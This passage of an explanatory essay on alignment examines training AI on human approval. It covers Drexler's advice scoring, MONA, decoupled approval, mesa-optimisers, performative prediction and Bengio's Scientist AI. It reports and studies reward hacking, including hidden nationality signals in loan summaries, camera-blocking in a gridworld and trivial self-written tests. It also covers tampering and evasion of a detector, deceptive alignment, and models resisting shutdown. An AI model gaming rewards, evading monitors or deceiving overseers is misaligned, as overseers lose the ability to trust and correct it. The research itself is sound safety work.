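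Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy did not recur. They didn't repeat the study with human judges, the training with the task-specific reward model, or the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short.

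The critique badly weakens the claim that standard training with paid raters teaches models to mislead people, but the judges did approve more wrong answers after training. Together, the two studies suggest that a system learns to persuade when persuasion is easier than being right. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that models trained directly on correctness became more accurate, and that their wrong answers misled the judges far less often.

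A hospital planning model could easily be in the same position as the model with the shortened passages. If neither the planning model nor the managers who rate its plans have data on how many patients return to the emergency room, training on the managers' ratings can improve only how the plans sound. Giving the data to both would help more than making the approval model more accurate.

### Scoring advice by its worth if accepted

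An adviser trained to produce results gains from having its advice accepted, which gives it an incentive to manipulate the person who decides. Drexler proposes removing this incentive by scoring advice on the result it would produce if the person accepted it. He does not claim the idea is new.

Suppose the honest advice would be worth 10 to the hospital if the managers followed it, and the flattering advice would be worth 7.

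| Advice | Chance of acceptance | Worth if accepted | Chance × worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Flattering | 90% | 7 | 6.3 |

Suppose honest advice is worth 10 if accepted and is accepted half the time, while flattering advice is worth 7 if accepted and is accepted 90% of the time. An adviser scored on results offers the flattering advice, which is worth 6.3 on average, compared with 5 for the honest advice. If the adviser is instead scored on what its advice would be worth if accepted, it offers the honest advice.

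On these numbers the hospital does better on average with the flattery, so Drexler's rule lowers its average result. The argument for the rule is that an adviser scored on results will use every means of raising the chance of acceptance. Advice worth only 5.1 would score higher than the honest advice if its wording made acceptance certain. Drexler expects such an adviser to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks as well, and the managers would then have no reliable figures with which to notice the loss.

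The rule also affects how the hospital can use its approval model. This model estimates how likely the managers are to accept a plan, which gives the 50% and the 90%. If engineers multiply those estimates into the planner's score, they create the incentive that Drexler wants to remove. They avoid this if they give the estimates to the managers, or to a filter that the planner isn't trained against.

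Drexler's rule doesn't reward the adviser for explaining itself clearly. A clear version and a garbled version of the same honest advice are both worth 10 if accepted. Developers who want clear advice have to reward clarity separately, for example by testing whether managers can answer questions about a plan after reading it. Drexler also proposes that the adviser present several options with their expected costs, benefits and risks, leaving out only those that another option beats on every count. The managers then choose, and the adviser gains nothing from steering them towards one option.

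### When acceptance carries information

Drexler justifies the rule by arguing that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how probable the action is. This is true only if acceptance reveals nothing about the situation.

Suppose half of all hospitals have plenty of home nurses, and early discharge is worth 16 in those hospitals and 4 in the others. The managers know how many nurses they have, but the adviser doesn't. The adviser can word the same advice plainly or make it sound so demanding that only a few well-staffed hospitals are willing to try it.

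| Wording | Well-staffed hospitals that accept | Other hospitals that accept | Average worth where accepted | Average worth if every hospital did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 13.6 | 10 |
| Off-putting | 20% | 0% | 16 | 10 |

If engineers score the adviser by the average result at the hospitals that accepted, it will choose the off-putting wording, and most of the hospitals that would have benefited will turn the plan down. The adviser has again learned to manipulate the managers' choices, this time by discouraging the hospitals that would lower its average.

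To avoid this, the engineers have to treat acceptance as an *intervention*. They should ask what the advice would be worth if a hospital followed it for a reason unrelated to its situation, such as a coin toss. Statisticians write this quantity as E[worth | do(accepted)] to distinguish it from E[worth | accepted]. It is 10 for both wordings, so the adviser gains nothing from the wording.

Ordinary records don't contain this quantity, because they show results only for hospitals that chose the plan. Developers could run trials that assign the plan at random, or use a separate forecasting model. A forecaster trained on ordinary records without correction would learn 13.6 instead of 10.

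An adviser that treats acceptance as an intervention also ignores what the managers know. Suppose a plan is worth 30 in one hospital in five and −10 in the rest. If every hospital followed it, the average would be −2, so the adviser would never suggest it. But well-informed managers would adopt it only where it helped. The adviser can solve this by putting the condition in the advice, for example "if you have at least ten home nurses". Hospitals without the nurses would then do nothing, and the average would rise to 6.

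The measure of worth also has to be independent of flattery. If engineers measure worth by how satisfied the managers feel a week later, the flattering advice could score higher than the honest advice and be selected by Drexler's rule.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators. They propose a predictor whose training never depends on the effects of its own deployed answers and whose training data keeps claims separate from facts. For example, a hospital manager's praise for a plan to discharge patients early would be recorded as "the manager said the plan was good", not "the plan is good". An approval model built this way could predict the praise without treating it as evidence that patients would do well. So far the design is theoretical, and Bengio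 and colleagues specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but don't give a complete method for it.

### Competition for approval

Developers may know how to build the honest adviser and still not sell it. Drexler warns that incentives are perverse if AI companies compete and measure success by demand. He compares the result with news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates appetite whether or not it is healthy. He expects competition to favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices unless something counteracts this effect. In the hospital example, a company paid for each accepted recommendation would earn 80% more from the flattering adviser.

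OpenAI's reversal is some evidence that flattery can be corrected even when users like it, since the company withdrew a version that users in its trial had liked. But it acted only after a very noticeable change in a very widely used product. A rival that flattered its users slightly more each month might never provoke the same reaction.

### Raters who know more

Another approach is to change who gives the ratings, or what they know when they give them.

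Developers can collect ratings from outside raters, who have no stake in the user's belief that the answer flatters. Williams and colleagues add that a system usually knows nothing about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues had five outside raters judge each pair of answers about the misconceptions, without internet access. The raters tended to prefer truthful explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Wen and colleagues also used outside judges, who still approved most of the wrong answers about the passages after the model was trained. Outside raters reduce the reward for flattery, but they are no better than users at judging facts they can't check.

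AI assistance could help raters check a model's work. Researchers have tried having AI systems split a task into smaller parts, write tests for a program, criticise an answer, or debate each other in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues point out that most of these studies never tested the methods on errors that are hard for people to see, which are the ones raters need help with. They also tried to catch such errors by reading a model's internal activity. This method had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

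The remaining option is to ask for ratings later. Many of the tricks described above work because people give a rating before they learn the result. A user who gives a thumbs-up when told that a booking is complete would change the rating on learning at the airport that it isn't. If managers rate the early-discharge plan six months after adopting it, they will know how many patients came back, so leaving that number out of the plan's description will do much less to raise its rating.

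Waiting to see the consequences of advice can take years. It would be quicker to simulate the outcome of following the advice and show it to the raters before they give a rating.

At the hospital, a forecaster would write a short forecast of the six months after early discharge, and the managers would read it and rate the plan. This works only if the forecaster is not rewarded for high ratings. If engineers trained it on the managers' ratings, it would learn to predict pleasant futures. The forecast also has to cover what matters, because one limited to costs and bed numbers would leave out a frightened patient sent home to an empty house.

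Ratings given after real consequences have a different weakness. They reward the planner for whatever the managers see six months later, which gives it a reason to tamper with the reported results. If it can act on the hospital's records, it could have returning patients recorded as new cases.

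## Rewarding each step by approval instead of by results

A planner that records returning patients as new cases earns nothing for it until the managers give their ratings six months later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough by itself. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user.

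Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released MONA in January 2025 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. Lindner, a co-author, described the method on AXRP. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *Myopic optimisation* trains each step only on that step's own reward, not on anything the agent earns later. *Non-myopic approval* is an overseer's judgement, made before she sees any results, of how useful a step will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer rather than the training, much as in Christiano's approval-directed agents.

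### Two training objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the present step, R₂ and R₃ are the expected rewards for the next two, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after R₁ with A₁, the overseer's approval of the present step:

R₁ + A₁

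Suppose the hospital's planner can either change how the hospital records returning patients or fix a clash in the operating schedule. Let γ be 1.

| Step | Reward now | Expected later reward | Manager's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the records | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fix the schedule | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favours changing the records over fixing the schedule, and MONA reverses this preference. It works even if the manager doesn't connect the change with a rating six months away, because she gives the change a low rating when she sees no use in it. Engineers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice bad behaviour, which doesn't help with behaviour nobody notices.

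Developers who train chatbots on ratings of single answers already do something close to this. MONA matters more for agents trained on the result of a whole run.

An agent trained short-sightedly can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step towards it, much as language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval MONA finds the best possible behaviour, and that if A₁ is the reward an expert would go on to earn after the step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so the agent departs from it only for something that scores higher. This gives MONA an advantage over training an agent to imitate people, which can at best match their performance.

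### What the agent gains from influencing

The central theorem is about incentives. Farquhar and colleagues draw the training process as a diagram, with arrows from each action to the situation it produces, from that situation to the next, and from each situation to its reward. An agent has an incentive to control something if arrows lead from one of the agent's actions, through that thing, to a quantity that training maximises.

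Under ordinary training, every later situation and reward lies on such a path. Under MONA, training maximises only the present reward and approval, so the paths stop there. The planner gains from influencing those two and the situation they depend on, but not from arranging what the managers will see in six months.

The agent still gains from winning the manager's approval by any means available. If it describes the change to the records as a way to cut paperwork and she rates it at 0.5, MONA will then favour the change.

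The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a short-sighted agent could still find an exploit by accident if a step that sets it up happens to earn a good reward by itself. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than searching for exploits. They also give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, so looking further ahead doesn't always earn more.

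### Tests that are easy to pass

Their first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. Each test paired an input with the output a correct program should give. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score was mostly the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length.

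With ordinary training, the model eventually wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The reward was high, but the programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the tests and programs were scored in the same way, but the program's score no longer counted towards the reward for writing the tests. The model trained this way earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, including one that sorted the list correctly.

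A developer who compared the two models by measured reward would have chosen the worse one. Detecting the difference required tests that the model did not help write, and developers often lack an equivalent for vaguer work such as research or hospital planning.

The MONA model probably didn't learn to write thorough tests, since nothing rewarded coverage, but training gave it no incentive to make them easier. The set-up was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which gave training something to improve.

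### Loan decisions and nationality

In another experiment, the same model handled invented loan applications in two steps. It summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its summary. A second language model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

The researchers built the data so that cheating would pay. They labelled applications by whether income exceeded expenses, flipped 30% of the labels at random, then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. Nationality therefore predicted the right answer every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only cash flow could average at most

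0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model trained with MONA scored about that. The model with ordinary training scored higher, and its penalties for mentioning nationality stayed close to zero. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, and the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. With "Welsh" changed to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income.

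In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone. They think Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that monitoring teaches a model to hide things, but the comparison between the two kinds of training is still valid because both models had the same monitor.

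Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the exploit involved two steps. They had an untrained copy of Gemini make the decisions from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the exploit relied on a tone that would sway any reader. Later the trained model did much better than the copy, because it had learned to write summaries that it could read better than other readers could.

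Ordinary training doesn't always find such strategies. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent was certain to value the item more in half of the auctions, so they could have taken turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried to coordinate, for instance by hinting at their limits in comments, but they settled into ordinary competitive bidding, just as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the complicated training set-up and treat the result as inconclusive.

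### The camera in the gridworld

The third experiment allowed longer plans and used a version of a puzzle that Stuart Armstrong devised in 2015. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares and pushes two boxes towards a hole in one corner. It earns a point for each box that goes in and loses a hundredth of a point for each move. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it detects a box falling in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box, but it can get both in if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them.

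The researchers trained agents that counted rewards over different numbers of steps. Agents that counted the fewest steps behaved as intended, and those that counted more learned to block the camera. The approval was as good as approval can be, because it was calculated from how well an ideal agent would do after each step. When the researchers added random errors to it, agents that counted few steps more often failed to do the task at all. Counting slightly more steps fixed this, and for many settings there was a number of steps that let agents solve the task without blocking the camera.

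In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed up to three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead the researchers could safely let it optimize. A developer could use this to trade some safety for performance, but would have to guess how complicated the easiest exploit is.

MONA could also undo reward hacking. One set of runs started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and training with MONA turned it into one that pushed in a single box. So MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the exploit.

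### Approval that depends on results

All of this requires the overseer to judge each step without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval does depend on results by changing how they approved the loan summaries. A frozen model, which no longer learned, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

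The exploit came back even though the decision-maker was frozen. The summary-writer learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the decision-maker responded to that tone without being trained to. Freezing the decision-maker prevents the two models from learning a code together, but the summary-writer can still learn to influence its decisions.

This is a problem for showing raters a forecast before they rate advice. An accurate forecaster would predict that the hospital will report few returning patients after the planner changes the records, and managers who read that forecast would approve of the change. Better forecasts of what managers will see would therefore make them more likely to approve the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on the overseer's own foresight and deal with flattery by other means.

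They rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at her approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She imagines finishing the job herself and asks whether the step would help | She rejects good steps that she couldn't follow up |
| She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | She can misjudge it |
| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that an exploit will pay and not tell her |
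| She finishes the job herself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent can nudge her into completing an exploit |
| The AI finishes the job in a simulator | It can use any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The AI finishes the job in reality | This is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the approach in the second row to be right in most cases, and their main experiments used approval of that kind. On the ward, the manager would read a proposed step and the log so far, then say how much she thinks the step will help. She could ask the agent for an explanation, though this would also give it more ways to mislead her.

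### Decoupled approval

MONA doesn't stop an agent from corrupting the rating of the step it is taking now. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) is an earlier paper on that problem. It starts with agents that learn from approval and count only the present step, then adds *decoupling*. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and learns only from the overseer's feedback on the other.

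Suppose the ward's agent can do its work, which the manager rates at 0.6, or edit the rating form so that every score goes up by 1, which she rates at 0.1. With ordinary feedback, it receives 0.6 for working and 1.1 for editing the form, so it learns to edit the form. With decoupled feedback, it receives the following:

| Action it carries out | Score when it asks about working | Score when it asks about editing the form |
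|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Edit the form | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Asking about work scores 0.5 more in both rows. Editing the form raises both scores equally, so it gives the agent no reason to edit more often. Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, each training update is the same as it would be if nobody had tampered with the feedback.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score. If the agent could edit the form so that only questions about editing it scored 10, decoupling wouldn't help. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break the assumption. They add that no method can learn from feedback that an agent can corrupt without limit, because the agent could replace every score with the same number.

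They tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encoded the agent's feedback, and the agent could push or throw the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed greatly from the true feedback.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
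| Approval, two algorithms | 26% and 18% | 9.5 and 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, the same two algorithms | 12% and 6% | 11.9 and 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows that an agent with nothing to gain still knocked into the blocks in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval. Agents trained with it threw the blocks when they passed them on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed much of what was left. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the results don't show how the method would work with human overseers. Each figure also averages only two training runs.

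Uesato and colleagues also trained a detector to penalise tampering. It fired in every tampering episode of an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and the detector did not fire in 46% of all episodes.

Decoupling protects the channel that carries the rating, but it doesn't correct errors in the rater's judgement. If the manager is persuaded that changing the records cuts paperwork, she will rate that action highly whether the agent takes it or only asks about it.

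### Replacing perfect approval with a learned model

Approval in the gridworld came from a calculation of the ideal behaviour, which no developer will have for a real task. Developers would more likely train an approval model. Heath (2026) tried this in the same gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

Heath first examined data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. In that data, the agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

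Heath then trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves, one to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and one to predict whether it belonged to hacking. The approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task.

The agent may have avoided hacking only because it could barely push a box and so had little opportunity to block the camera. This run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath notes that longer training might bring back either the ability or the hacking. The experiment was one author's small pilot in one toy environment, mostly with a single run per setting, and AI agents did some of the work.

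Even so, the pilot shows that the approval model is the part of MONA that most needs testing. It serves as a reward model, so training can still overoptimise it one step at a time.

### The cost, and when to pay it

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In their programming experiment, a model could cheat by writing a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. They argue that such tricks are easier to detect and prevent than a strategy spread over many steps, because one step gives an agent fewer options and keeps it in situations familiar to people. As with Christiano's agents, this holds only if the steps are small. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too small to cause unacceptable harm.

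Like Christiano's agents, MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons people can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled expert players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating each move in advance would have marked it down. That would be a pure loss in Go, where the score measures exactly what the designers want. At the hospital, a strange plan with excellent results might be a discovery or a trick with the records. Giving up both makes sense when the possible harm from tricks far outweighs the possible benefit of discoveries.

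For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues recommended in 2025 against training existing systems with MONA. They thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They would change that advice if important kinds of reward hacking became impossible to detect or fix, especially once models looked able to copy themselves.

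Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Suppose a scanner catches an agent that earns money online sending malicious software. If engineers then train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the software earns no extra approval, even if the overseer has never thought about compression. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

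### Ngo's doubt about short-sighted training

In 2020, Ngo published several arguments against myopic training. One is that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted thinking. If the manager approves of whatever she believes will lower costs over the year, an agent that learns to predict her approval has to learn what lowers costs over the year, including that more control over budgets and staff would help. It has then learned the same plans that ordinary training would have taught it, but from her beliefs instead of real results.

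Ngo also pointed out that approval makes people do the hard part, which is working out where each step leads. With ordinary rewards, the manager only has to recognise a good result, and the agent works out how to get there. If she could predict perfectly where each step leads, she could also have written a perfect reward.

Defenders of myopic training accept most of this and reply, much as Christiano did, that small mistakes in approval do less damage than small mistakes in a reward. They expect the manager to see the agent trying to gain control of the budget and give that step a low rating. I find this reply less convincing when the agent makes a long series of harmless-looking requests for access.

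Farquhar and colleagues cite Ngo for a related limit. MONA removes a reward for multi-step exploits, but a model may still pursue them for reasons from outside this training, such as a character that its developers gave it earlier. Their experiments with Gemini could provide little evidence about this because each task had only two steps and the model had no private space to plan in.

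## Whether a system trained to predict acquires aims of its own

Predicting approval is a bounded task, but the loss only describes what training selects for, so a system that scores well could still be doing more internally than anyone intended. Publishing its predictions can also change the opinions it predicts, and rewarding accuracy can then reward the system for influencing those opinions.

### Goals that training produces by accident

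*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) separates what people have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an *optimiser* only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highest on an objective represented inside it.

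Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible parameter values. The network it produces is often more like the bottle cap. But for some tasks, the best parameter values might make the network carry out a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". Engineers choose the loss but not the network's internal objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

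Their example is an agent trained to find its way through mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things earn the same reward, and training can't distinguish them. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the agent that aims for red things would navigate competently to a red object instead of the door.

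An approval model might well do some kind of search. To predict how a town would react to losing its interpreters, it could search the possible objections for the one most likely to catch on. That search has a narrow objective and produces only a predicted level of approval. It would be more worrying if the network searched over its own answers for the one with the best effects on the world, by some standard of its own. Training on fixed survey data gives this second kind of search no advantage, because people gave their answers beforehand and no prediction can change them.

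Such training doesn't rule out the system acquiring its own aims, though. Hubinger and colleagues describe *deceptive alignment*, in which a network with some other objective learns enough about the training objective to score well on it in order to pursue its own. An approval model like this would predict accurately as long as accuracy served its objective. Once the hospital relied on it, it might predict 4% opposition to a plan that gave it access to more of the hospital's systems, when the true figure was 60%. If one in 10,000 plans is of this kind, a test on 5,000 plans has a 61% chance of containing none. Adding some to the test wouldn't help if the network could distinguish a test from real use.

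It is hard to say how likely a system trained to predict is to acquire aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues write that researchers understand very poorly which conditions lead training to produce mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that are themselves optimisers. Drexler's argument that bounded tasks need no open-ended goals shows that a system could do such tasks without those goals, but not that training would produce such a system. Giving the model no memory between questions makes a long deception harder, but the same parameters produce every answer, so they could produce the same bias every time.

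Developers will probably adapt a general language model instead of training an approval model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that such models may pick up human drives by learning to imitate human writing, even before training on human feedback rewards them for pleasing raters. They cite experiments in which language models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, or resisted shutdown when a task was unfinished. These experiments are only indirect evidence about approval models, but an approval model adapted from a language model may keep some of these habits.

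### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose the hospital publishes its model's prediction before each decision, including the one on the early-discharge plan. Of the town's residents, 5% will approve of the plan whatever they read, 5% will object whatever they read, and the other 90% will side with whichever group the forecast puts in the majority. So 95% will approve if the hospital announces 95% approval, and 5% will approve if it announces 5%. Both forecasts would be exactly right, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them.

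Suppose also that 60% would have approved if the hospital had published nothing. Announcing 60% would be a mistake, because approval would then rise to 95%.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

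They define two standards for a model whose predictions have such effects. Write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimises

E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the loss and Z is one example. Since θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower this number. One is to fit the data better, and the other is to change the data.

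A version of their coin-flipping example shows the difference. Suppose 60% of people would approve of a mildly popular plan if they saw no forecast, and each point a published forecast is above 50% raises approval by a quarter of a point. For a mildly unpopular plan, 40% would approve with no forecast, and each point below 50% lowers approval by a quarter of a point. The loss is the average squared gap between the forecast and each person's answer, counting approval as 1 and objection as 0.

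| Model | Forecast | Approval after publication | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits people who saw no forecast | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable under retraining | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Lowest loss after publication | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The last forecast is five points too high but still gets the best score. It moves the town's opinion further from an even split, and one-sided opinion is easier to predict.

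So engineers who reward accuracy measured after publication also reward steering, even if they don't intend to. If a developer tried ten versions of a model in ten towns and kept the one whose published forecasts came closest to later surveys, a version that exaggerated majorities would have an edge. The gain is tiny in this table, but it can be large. In the town that follows the majority, announcing 95% gives a loss of 0.0475, while a perfect but unpublished forecast of the original 60% gives 0.24.

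In a later overview with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two mechanisms learning and steering. They also discuss *performative power*, a measure of how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. One hospital's newsletter presumably has little of this power, but a model that hundreds of hospitals, councils and newspapers quote could have a lot.

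### What retraining does

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the loss is well behaved enough and small changes in the model change the data little enough. If the loss meets a further condition, stable and optimal models are close together. This is reassuring for the town in the table where people respond only slightly. The town that follows the majority breaks the condition about small changes, because moving the forecast from 49% to 51% moves approval from 5% to 95%.

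*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar result for models that update continually. It covers any method whose *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of examples. Many learning algorithms have this property, so a model that keeps learning from surveys about its own forecasts can be expected to settle on forecasts that agree with the opinions they helped create.

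Reaching such a point is not much of an achievement in itself. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that look for stable models converge to the model with the highest loss after deployment. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the outcomes, yet whose predictions no efficient computation can distinguish from those outcomes. So even if the hospital's published forecasts perfectly match later surveys, it can't conclude that the model understood the town.

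*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that publishing a forecast can also make it false. Suppose that announcing majority support mobilizes opponents and lowers approval to 30%, while announcing anything else mobilizes supporters and raises it to 70%. Then any number the hospital publishes will be wrong.

Most of this work is theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real dataset, but they modelled people's responses instead of observing them.

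### Separating development from use

Drexler proposes keeping the system people use separate from the process that builds it. A translation service doesn't need the tools for developing translation services, and a stable product is easier to test before release. Drexler writes that this separation can protect approval models from perverse feedback loops involving self-modification. For example, if a fixed model's prediction of 95% approval is published, the model can't learn from the survey that follows.

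But Drexler also wants developers to gather experience from every copy in use, including people's reactions, and use it for upgrades. The feedback loop can then run through the developer. If the hospital's supplier releases a new version every month, trained on last month's surveys, the system keeps changing even though each version is fixed. Perdomo and colleagues analyse this kind of retraining.

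The separation therefore works only if a rule limits what information passes from use back to development. Training on answers from people who never saw a forecast would satisfy such a rule, though such people become scarce if every newspaper prints the forecasts. The supplier also has to avoid choosing between versions of the model based on how accurate their published forecasts were. Customers could still make that choice by buying the model with the best record.

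### The Scientist AI predictor

Bengio and colleagues base a whole design, which they call the Scientist AI, on such a rule. Its central component is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training pushes the predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the beliefs a reasoner would hold after starting from a broad set of initial probabilities (the prior) and updating them on all the data by the rules of probability.

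Suppose the prior probability that early discharge harms patients is 20%. The data include the managers' praise for the plan, and such managers praise 90% of harmless plans and 70% of harmful ones. Praise is nearly as likely either way, so it lowers the probability of harm only to 16%. The data also include a measured rise in returning patients, which follows 80% of harmful plans and 10% of harmless ones. This raises the probability of harm to 61%.

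This calculation is possible only because the dataset separates what people said from what is true. For every recorded claim, the predictor must also consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. It is therefore trained to judge facts even in areas where its data consist almost entirely of people's opinions. The predictor is trained from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing language model with the same method could still give useful evidence about the approach.

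The other main requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, which means that the training objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions must not reward or penalise a predictor for the actual, expected or desired effects of people using its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. If developers later observe them, they can add them to the data for a future training run as ordinary records.

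The design treats a published forecast as an action with effects, which addresses the loop that this seems to reopen in Drexler's scheme. The record would be that the hospital announced a forecast of 95% approval and that 95% then approved. A predictor trained on many such records could separately estimate approval if the hospital announces 95% and approval if it announces nothing.

When several forecasts would each come true if published, the *scaffold*, the program around the predictor, chooses between them. It has to use explicit criteria that people can check, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast would come true, it can publish the one with the smallest error. Whoever writes the criteria still has some influence over the town, but other people can read the criteria and object. For the early-discharge plan, a sensible rule might be to publish nothing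 until people have given their opinions.

Consequence-invariance also has a formal version. If two possible futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, training must treat a predictor and its counterpart with the futures swapped in the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time and that published forecasts can influence. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by giving answers that push it up when it is below 10 and down when it is above. Its mirror image would steer the number to −10. A predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must give mirror-image answers in mirror-image situations, so it can't steer the number to 10.

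The predictor could still steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains and the predictor's language can express. Approving a hospital plan and rejecting it have different consequences and are hardly mirror images, so the rule about what training may reward probably matters more in practice than symmetry does.

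### A guardrail that predicts harm

The scaffold also uses the predictor to check the system's own answers. People first describe a harm in plain language. Before an answer is released, the predictor estimates the probability of that harm if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm are higher with release by at least a threshold amount.

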